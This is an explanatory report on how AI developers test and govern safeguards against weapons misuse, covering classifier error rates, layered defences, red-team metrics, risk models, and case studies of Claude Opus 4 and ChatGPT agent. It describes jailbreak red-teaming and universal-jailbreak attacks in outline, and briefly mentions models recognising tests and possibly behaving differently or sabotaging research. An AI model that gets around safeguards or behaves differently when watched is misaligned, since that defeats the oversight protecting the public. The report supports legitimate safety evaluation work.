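False alarms are a serious problem because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 95 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real. Blocking every flagged conversation would disrupt about 100,000 harmless ones a day, and that is too many for a team to read carefully. A second, slower check can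 clear most of the false alarms, but it may also let some dangerous conversations through by mistake.

Developers can run these checks in several ways. They can instruct a general language model to act as the classifier, which is easy to set up but expensive at scale. They can train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to develop but is cheaper to run and can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Probes are cheaper still. They are simple classifiers that detect warning signs in the model's internal calculations, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model. Human reviewers are better at judging unclear cases, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers to read their conversations.

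Because attackers adapt, red teams also measure how much time, money and skill they need to obtain a dangerous answer. The time they take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request, is particularly important. A safeguard will stop only careless people if testers can find one in ten minutes. If a skilled team finds none in thousands of hours, most novices will probably fail too, unless someone else finds a method and shares it.

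Developers also measure how long they take to notice a failure, stop the user and repair the gap. For account bans, OpenAI suggested measuring how many new accounts red teamers could open without detection, since a ban has little effect if the same person can quickly return.

### Three layers against one attacker

A hypothetical product has three safeguards. When a red team tests each one separately, the model's refusal training lets 10% of harmful attempts through, the input classifier 5%, and the output classifier 20%. If the safeguards fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all three is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

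But the layers may fail on the same attempts. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the refusal training. Suppose the input classifier misses half of these because the same wording defeats both layers. The output classifier lets through 20% of the remaining 50, so 10 attempts in 1,000 succeed, ten times as many as before.

Testing each layer separately could not reveal this difference, because the input classifier lets through 5% of attempts, or 50 in 1,000, in both cases. In the second case, all 50 also get past the refusal training. If the output classifier missed the same 50, the three layers together would stop no more attempts than the input classifier alone.

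This is why the Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards separately and together. Separate tests show developers which part to repair. A test of the whole system can show whether the parts fail together, and may reveal weaknesses in how they interact.

Even a success rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high if attackers can keep trying. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If the developer bans the attacker after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2% (1 − 0.999^20). With the overlapping layers, where 10 attempts in 1,000 succeed, the chance of a success within 20 attempts would be 18%.

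The ban therefore reduces the risk as much as a very good filter would, provided it lasts. An attacker who can open 50 accounts has 1,000 attempts again, and the chance of success returns to 63%. But if each new account takes a day to open, those attempts take about seven weeks, during which the developer may notice the pattern.

Getting past the safeguards once may not be enough to cause harm. A novice working on a weapon would probably need many answers over several months. If 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, getting 50 answers would take 50,000 attempts on average. But this assumes that one success doesn't help with the next attempt. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, almost every later attempt works until the developer fixes the flaw, so an average success rate can make a product look much safer than it is.

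### From test results to residual risk

Developers can collect these measurements and still not know how much harm to expect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of risk. The developer's safety case has to establish that the model does not increase the risk of large-scale harm above some threshold.

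The developer first claims that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. It then claims that its safeguards and response procedures keep the added risk on that route below T. Finally, it claims that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

To support the second claim, experts write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers try to get useful answers from the protected model, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each red teamer's results form a curve that shows the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent.

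The developer tells testers when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty, because actually banning them would keep interrupting the search for weaknesses. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

The developer then needs to know whether the extra time would stop real attackers. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

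R = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a success. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance that a novice succeeds after working for time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

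Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by making novices slower. If a novice needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model. The safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time needed to get past them for *r* requests, which the developer estimates from the red team's curves. The model assumes that the novice then has the same chance of success as before, only later:

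*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day. The work takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice finishes on day 80. Many people would have given up by then, which lowers the risk.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten attempted attacks a year. The average chance of success is 1% without the model, 6% with the unprotected model and 2% with the protected one. The unprotected model would add one successful attack every two years on average, and the protected model one every ten years. The safeguards would remove 80% of the added risk, but few people would call the remaining risk acceptable if each success were a catastrophe.

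The argument also has to hold after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. In the example, red teaming continues throughout the deployment, and the developer has one month to respond to signs of rising risk by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. The risk took three months to exceed the threshold because novices still needed time to complete the attack, so a one-month response was fast enough. The three-month figure depends on the example settings they chose and is not a finding about the real world.

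With this approach, the developer has to explain how a test result affects the risk, which red-team reports alone don't require. But Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false. For instance, it assumes that attempts are independent and that the AI model affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. They argue that developers can choose cautious values so that the errors overstate the risk. If the values are too cautious, though, the estimates will cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

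The capability estimates are uncertain too. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, left open whether AI help doubled the success rate or made no difference. A developer that used this result to estimate what an unprotected model adds would get a very wide range, even before considering the safeguards.

### When testers are weaker than attackers

A red team's failure to break the safeguards is good evidence only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. Internal teams know the system well but can have the same blind spots as the people who built it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the results, if anything, overstate the risk. Developers may then have to vet the testers more carefully, because that access is dangerous.

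Testers also need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them for successful attacks and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer, who could profit from a quick release. The testers should have the same information, money and online resources as a novice attacker, and can take the requests in whatever order they find easiest.

These precautions make the typical tester stronger than the typical novice, but a popular product has millions of users, and one exceptional person among them could find a method and publish it. The example also covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer would need to assess the risk from a criminal group with experts and a larger budget separately.

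As in capability tests, chance limits what testers can learn from a run of failed attempts. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 independent attempts succeed, they would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety evaluations rely too heavily on benchmarks, outside annotators and red teaming. They want developers to measure uplift directly, in studies with people. In the second stage, a developer could compare novices using the protected product with novices using only the internet. Such a trial would test the assumption that extra effort discourages people, but it would be slow, and volunteers may give up sooner than someone determined to cause harm.

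The test is also misleading if the model behaves differently in testing than in real use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Developers have since seen more signs that models recognise when they are being tested, so they would need to check this assumption again for each new model.

### How safeguards get weaker

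A safeguard can become less effective without any change to the product, because attackers find new methods. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Manual red-teaming may be a poor guide to how well a safeguard resists an attacker with such a tool, so developers have to repeat their tests as new methods appear.

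Safeguards inside the model can be fragile too. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was effective but might not survive fine-tuning. This is a serious limitation for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor or repair the copies.

Regular testing helps only if the developer can respond before the harm occurs. A month to respond may be enough for an attack that takes a novice most of a year, but it is far too long for one that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast threats as an open problem. Their argument is also harder to make when an attacker needs only a few answers or has many routes to harm, because the test requests may not cover all of those answers or routes. Both difficulties are likely to arise with cyberattacks.

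### How much risk is acceptable?

A developer with an exact estimate of the residual risk would still have to decide whether that risk was small enough. Anthropic promised to keep risk at "acceptable levels" and OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". A safety team can't tell from these words whether one extra successful attack every hundred years would be too many.

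The casualty and damage figures in the frameworks define how bad an event must be to count as severe, but they set no limit on how likely such an event is allowed to be.

Clymer and colleagues also leave the value of T open, but they suggest comparing the protected model with a less capable model that has no safeguards. If the two pose similar risks, the developer could treat the protected model as if it belonged in the lower category. This avoids having to defend a number from scratch, but it assumes that the risk in the lower category was acceptable and that someone has measured it.

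T is a limit on expected harm, so a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths a year. Many people would consider the first much worse, because a disaster on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and governments. Some might accept more risk from a model that speeds up medical research. Red-team results can't settle these disagreements, and the people who would bear the risk usually have no say in the decision.

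The AI Security Institute published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* with the example safety case in May 2025. The paper addresses the question of which measures of a safeguard developers should use and what limits they should set for a given level of risk. It presents the safety case as one possible answer and says some developers will probably need stricter limits than others. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed deciding which safeguards are sufficient against cyberattacks as one of its members' tasks.

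A developer could at least publish the value of T it uses and the assumptions behind its estimate. Others could then recalculate the risk with fewer attempts, more patient attackers or weaker filters, and see whether the decision to deploy still holds. Clymer and colleagues have put an interactive version of their model online, where anyone can try this with the example figures.

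## How did the two stages work for the first models treated as dangerous?

Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were the first models that Anthropic and OpenAI put through both stages because they might help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards it requires for models at its "High" biological threshold. Neither company had concluded that its model had crossed the relevant threshold, but neither could rule it out. Both models are now far behind the frontier and Anthropic has since replaced its procedure, so these cases show only how the practice began.

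### Testing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic concentrated on biology because it considered pandemics among the worst possible outcomes. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, the US National Nuclear Security Administration did the testing and gave the company only high-level results, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

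Anthropic tested several versions of the model saved during training, including helpful-only ones. Some versions were better at biology and others at hacking or autonomous work, so the company included every version's scores in the capability report.

Most of the tests of Opus 4 were "rule-out" evaluations. If a model does badly on one of these, Anthropic can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability, but a good score doesn't show that the model has it. To show that it does, Anthropic needs "rule-in" evaluations, which are harder to run and usually involve trials with people.

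| Test | Anthropic's mark | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the mark, like the previous model |
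| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
| Designing virus DNA that evades screening by DNA suppliers | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No complete success |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used the internet, and another also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, but every participant made at least one critical error.

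The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8. The company still judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger, which was reasonable with such small groups. If the internet group had scored 20% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of 3.15. The upper mark of fivefold was poorly suited to the trial, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's 25%.

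The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI. But Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a weak proxy for a real attack. In the later laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI made no detectable difference to how many completed the core tasks.

The virology tasks were more worrying. The model had to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for obtaining a pathogen, and one of its two scores was above the rule-in mark. But both scores were based on its best work over five attempts, and an attacker may not know which attempt is right. Deloitte's experts questioned the model for three days and found a substantially higher risk at some steps towards a weapon. The model also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

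### Acting without a finding

Anthropic decided that it could neither confirm nor rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training. Its policy then required it to act as though the model had. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the decision as a precaution and said that testing would continue.

Anthropic had started preparing months earlier. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below the threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready in time and to learn from running them. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it might remove or adjust them if it later found that Opus 4 was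 below the threshold.

Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, kept the ordinary ASL-2 protections. Novices who used it scored only 1.7 times as high as the control group, and Deloitte's experts rated it about as dangerous as Sonnet 3.7. But it scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, which put it in the middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. "Ruled out" here meant that Anthropic cleared the model on the evidence as a whole, without requiring it to pass every test.

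### Checking the next threshold

Anthropic used three further sets of biology tests to check whether Opus 4 had also reached the next threshold, which concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. If it had, stronger protections would not be enough.

In the first test, the model answered questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. It averaged 0.45, against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic treated the small difference as weak evidence that the danger had not grown much. It declined to give the test more weight because comparing each model only with the one before can miss a gradual rise past a threshold. The question writers expected human experts to score only about 10%, so both models may already have been well above expert level.

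The second set had six computational tasks on analysing and modifying pathogens. The models scored clearly below the rule-out mark on four. On the other two, many answers scored above it, but some of the high scores came from finding published answers instead of working out new ones. Finally, an outside expert spent two days discussing weapon design with helpful-only versions of Opus 4. The expert found some uplift in at least one place but no overall improvement over Sonnet 3.7.

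Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the threshold. The evidence supports the claim that Opus 4 was not much better than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, at this kind of work. The evidence about its absolute level of danger is weaker, because two of the three checks assumed that Sonnet 3.7 was safe.

The policy also had a threshold for automated AI research. Opus 4 passed one of the two preliminary tests, a data-cleaning task. On the other, it solved an average of only 16.6 of 42 hard software problems. All the staff Anthropic surveyed agreed that the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. In its pilot sabotage risk report that October, Anthropic (2025) again placed Opus 4 below this threshold.

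### What the safeguards had to stop

Anthropic made its case for the product's protections in an internal document and published a redacted version as the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The company's policy required protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to find the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to block every route or stop every attack, and it set no numerical limit on the risk.

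The argument assumes that a novice attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, as Anthropic expected after consulting biosecurity experts. A trick that produces one dangerous answer would be of little use to them, so the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks that do not reduce the quality of the answers.

The main protection was a pair of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that check requests and answers in real time and can block either. To build them, Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

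Other measures were meant to catch what the classifiers missed. Slower monitoring software looked for jailbreaks after they had happened, and contractors searched public forums and black markets for them. A bounty programme paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the classifiers, and Anthropic vetted the applicants by hand.

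Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One required a second person to approve any access to them. The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. A model's weights are a very large file, so a thief forced to copy them slowly is more likely to get caught. Anthropic called this control preliminary and said it still had to lower the limits.

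### The evidence that they worked

Anthropic's largest test was a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

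These results came from older classifiers. The versions that Anthropic deployed were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat. The challenge also used chemical questions, while the deployed classifiers covered biology. The company therefore ran automated tests on the near-final system:

| Material tested | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Requests from an internal trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
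| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks (about 10,000 versions) | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from earlier bounty testing | 98.3% (earlier classifiers: 93.1%) |
| Virology questions with images | 72.3% |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark | 64.6% |

The last two figures are lower, but Anthropic didn't expect the classifiers to block everything in those tests, because the people who wrote them had deliberately left out the most dangerous questions. The high figures measure resistance only to attacks that somebody had already found.

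Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, one had an unprotected model, and one had a protected model and a tool that ran a known jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the others. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

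This experiment measured how much help reaches a person, which is what matters. But with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it tested only one jailbreak. The public challenge had a similar result. On seven of the eight questions, jailbroken answers contained less relevant detail than those of a helpful-only model. But the challengers could move on as soon as an answer passed, so they had little reason to seek the best one.

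The company then measured how quickly it could repair a gap. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, generated variations on the older half, and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and testing an hour or two, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The repair also raised the share of harmless questions blocked in one advanced biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%.

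Anthropic estimated that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could still mean 36 to 73 days a year. It considered the remaining risk acceptable because someone who needs steady advice for three months would keep losing access. These interruptions would be much less of a hindrance to someone who can collect enough advice in a single day. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't say with confidence how likely such short attacks were, and left them out of its main analysis. The case for the safeguards therefore depends on the judgement that novices need prolonged help.

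### o3: close to the threshold, but under it

OpenAI had faced a similar decision a month before Opus 4, when it released o3 and the smaller o4-mini. They were the first models it assessed under the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The results in their system card (OpenAI, 2025) were also mixed. Helpful-only versions could bring together information on all five stages of making a biological threat. All the models beat the average human score on virology questions with images, but so did the much older GPT-4o.

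The models did less well on harder questions. OpenAI gave them laboratory protocols with serious errors and asked how to fix them. One model, a helpful-only o3 with web access, beat the 42% scored by a typical scientist with a doctorate, but none reached the experts' combined score of 54%. The models also fell short of the experts' combined score of 80% on questions about practical know-how that rarely appears in print.

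OpenAI wrote that several of its tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But its Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 was below the High threshold, so the framework did not require a Safeguards Report and the formal process ended.

OpenAI added safeguards anyway. A reasoning model monitored conversations and could block dangerous answers. Red teamers spent about a thousand hours collecting 309 unsafe conversations, and in a simulation the monitor would have missed four of them, a recall of 98.7%. OpenAI said the simulation left out attackers who change tactics after being blocked, and that it relied on human monitoring to catch them. So o3 had a second-stage safeguard and a test of it, but OpenAI didn't have to argue in a Safeguards Report that the protection was sufficient.

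Anthropic would probably have decided differently, because "on the cusp" is hard to reconcile with its own requirement that a model be comfortably below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent: treated as High

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and work through long tasks on its own computer. This time the company treated the model as High in biology and chemistry. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The threshold for High had not changed since April, but OpenAI now handled a model close to it differently.

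The decision triggered the second stage, which had not been required for o3. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, including some that could also serve legitimate research. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology and passed them to a slower reasoning model, which classified whether an answer was dangerous enough to block. The company could also suspend the accounts of people who repeatedly made dangerous requests. It tested the model's refusals and the monitors separately, and brought in expert red teamers, some from outside the company, who found weaknesses for OpenAI to fix before launch.

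OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, which was the Safety Advisory Group's standard for recommending release. As with Opus 4, this judgement covered the protections as a whole.

### Is "cannot rule out" a good reason to act?

In both cases, uncertainty about the result of the first stage was enough to start the second. The main advantage of this approach is speed, since a company can release the model while it continues testing. Anthropic found that assessments take longer as models get closer to a threshold, because the easy tests stop being informative. A company that waited for proof would have to hold the model back for months or release it with weaker protection.

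The objection is that the company may never find out whether the model crossed the threshold. Once the stronger safeguards are running, a definite answer changes little about the product, and the trials needed to get one are slow and expensive. Anthropic had foreseen that this uncertainty could last. With the model released after Opus 4, the company's attention seems to have moved to the next threshold. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists the biology tests under two headings, with "ASL-4 rule-out" first and "Additional ASL-3" second.

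A developer that doesn't know how much an unprotected model helps can't work out how much risk its safeguards remove, how strong they have to be, or whether its threshold was in the right place. The precaution also burdens users for as long as it lasts, including researchers whose harmless questions the classifiers block.

Precaution also requires that the stronger safeguards already exist. Anthropic could apply the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it had spent months building them. It had not yet worked out protections for the next biological threshold, and its policy at the time said only that a future update would describe them. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out that threshold too, it would have had no matching safeguards ready.

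For a single release, the case for acting is stronger, because a company can later remove an unnecessary filter but can't recall a weapon. The objection applies better to what happens afterwards. A company could set a date for either finishing the rule-in tests or explaining why it can't, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did so for these models. OpenAI's 2026 finding on Astra's cyber abilities showed that definite answers are possible.

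The safeguards from 2025 have since faced stronger attacks. Anthropic based its estimate of one day in five to ten on the assumptions that universal jailbreaks would be rare and that it could fix them quickly. The AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026 makes the first assumption harder to defend.

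## Who decides, and how do developers' procedures differ?

The tests of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent left much to judgement, and in each case people at the company that wanted to release the model made the final decision. Outsiders may supply evidence or advice, but a developer's own executives usually decide whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough. Developers differ in who those executives are, who can overrule them, and what they have to show.

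### From the report to the decision

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report each went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the company had made its case and whether to deploy the model. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consulted on changes to the policy. The board had to approve those changes, but neither it nor the Trust had to approve a release.

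Anthropic also asked internal teams and outside experts to comment on the reports. It expected to collect comments on high-stakes issues before deciding, but otherwise it generally used them to improve its methods for the next model, so a serious criticism could arrive after the release.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviewed major contracts, settled unclear passages in the policy, and received reports that the company had broken it. This made one person clearly answerable for the policy, but it allowed that person to interpret a rule, apply it, and then handle a complaint about the result.

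At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

The advisory group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms that the leadership can renew, so a member who often opposed releases might not be reappointed. The chair makes the final decision within the group, but the leadership can decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying. OpenAI does document the group's decisions and reasons, so if the leadership overrides the group's advice, the board can find out what that advice was.

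Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework. OpenAI has also published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal obligations, but describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

### When the safeguards fall short

A developer with inadequate safeguards has options between a full release and no release. If Anthropic couldn't meet its ASL-3 standards immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up. The company might block certain answers, pass questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model, or make its monitoring more sensitive. It might also move the model's weights to an isolated network to prevent theft. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed the product least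 for customers.

If interim measures weren't enough, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would delete them. It expected to need these steps only rarely, but promised to rehearse emergencies, including a pause in training.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds safeguards insufficient, it tries to keep its recommendations as targeted as possible and minimize disruption. But OpenAI must halt further development of any model that reaches its highest level, "Critical", until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so the length of a halt would depend partly on how demanding the company chose to be.

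Meta has softened its wording. Its February 2025 framework prescribed "Stop" for models at the Critical level and "Do not release" for those at the High level. Since April 2026, its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has prescribed "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". This is a smaller change than it looks, because Meta had promised to stop development only if it couldn't mitigate the risk. Meta also made the levels easier to reach. Previously, a model reached one only if it would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe, but now it generally does so if it could "substantially contribute" to one. More models may therefore need safeguards, but Meta can still develop and deploy them if the safeguards work.

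In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for halting deployment, which don't protect against theft of the weights during training or harm the model causes while the developer's own staff are using it.

### How Google DeepMind and Meta decide

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" for models that might cause harm that is significant but not severe.

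The company runs early warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold for each critical level. The alert should come before a model reaches the level, early enough to allow for progress before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. Most plans involve safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, staff may change the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but it also lets the company change a threshold after a model has passed it.

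A model that reaches either kind of level needs an assessment of its residual risk, and at a critical level the company must add a safety case. The "appropriate governance function" must then accept the risk before an external release. Google DeepMind doesn't say which people or office this is, and its governance chapter is a single paragraph. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the new version an improvement overall but called the governance section "thin" and external accountability limited. The criticism is fair, because a reader can't tell whether the person who accepts the risk is also responsible for launching the product.

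Google DeepMind doesn't require this review for internal use of a model when the danger is misuse, because it considers background checks and access limits sufficient to protect against misuse by its own staff. It does require the review for high-risk internal use when the danger comes from automated AI research or a misaligned model.

Meta describes its procedure as "anticipate; evaluate and mitigate; decide". Staff begin by comparing the planned model with similar ones and holding workshops on possible threats. They then test the model, usually in a version without safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign it a risk level. After Meta has added safeguards and assessed the residual risk, either of them can approve the model, ask for more tests or demand better protection. Elsewhere, Meta's framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment,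 so it isn't clear whether the director can approve a release alone.

Meta publishes some of its thresholds. For example, it rates a model no higher than "moderate" for the main cyber threats if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and delays deployment until harder tests are complete. Like Anthropic, Meta counts an unfinished assessment against the model.

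Meta's example of a test for biological safeguards is BioTIER. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks. Publishing these numbers lets outsiders dispute them, and the 40% threshold looks low, because a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to more than half of the requests that use these attacks, and an attacker can keep trying. Meta says it may demand more where the risk is higher, and it also requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand realistic attacks.

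### Amazon, Microsoft and the burden of proof

In the passage that METR quotes from Amazon's framework, Amazon's development team applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold. An inconclusive result would not meet that condition. Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent without that demonstration, so under Amazon's wording a similar model might have been released with ordinary protections.

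Microsoft rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, using written descriptions rather than test scores. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), updated in February, leaves less capable models to the company's general AI governance programme.

The table compares the five procedures with the most detailed rules:

| Developer and version | What starts the second stage | What the developer must show | Who decides | Is internal use covered? |
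|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Anthropic can't show that the model is far enough below a threshold | The protections meet the ASL-3 standards, and the model is far enough below the next threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, with access controls and monitoring |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (under revision) | The Safety Advisory Group finds that the model has crossed a threshold | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Large-scale use of models with High cyber abilities; all development at the Critical level |
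| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The model reaches a tracked or critical level | Residual risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels | An unnamed "governance function" | Only high-risk use, and only for AI research and misalignment |
| Meta, April 2026 | Tests without safeguards put the model at High or Critical | Safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, through regular risk assessments |
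| xAI, June 2026 | No separate trigger | Each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin | Not named in the rules for accepting risk | Development and use, in general terms |

The procedures differ most in how they treat internal use. A developer concerned mainly about terrorists among its customers has little reason to assess a model that only its own engineers can use. But if the model itself might sabotage research or break out of a test environment, the danger starts as soon as those engineers use it.

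### When the two stages merge

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, has one decision where other developers have two. The company carries out a full risk assessment at least once a year, and may run smaller ones when it updates a model or after a serious incident. It then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it isn't, xAI may limit some functions to trusted customers, add controls, or repeat the assessment.

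xAI doesn't test only the model with its safeguards on. Its benchmarks measure dangerous abilities as well as refusals. But it doesn't have to reach a finding about those abilities before it judges the safeguards, and it makes no commitment to test a version that won't refuse. The stages can therefore merge in practice, because a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge might mean only that the model refused.

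Leaving out safety training might not solve this problem, because xAI reports that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety training data. To measure their full ability, xAI would have to train a version specifically to comply, as Anthropic did for its capability tests. In December 2025, METR listed seven companies whose frameworks addressed drawing out a model's full ability, and xAI was not among them.

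Combining the stages lets a developer assess the overall risk of the whole product, which is what matters to the public who will use it. But the result is little help in judging what someone could do with stolen weights or a new jailbreak, and it is hard for outsiders to check. xAI promised quantitative thresholds in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). The 2026 version mentions thresholds and risk tiers but gives no numbers for them.

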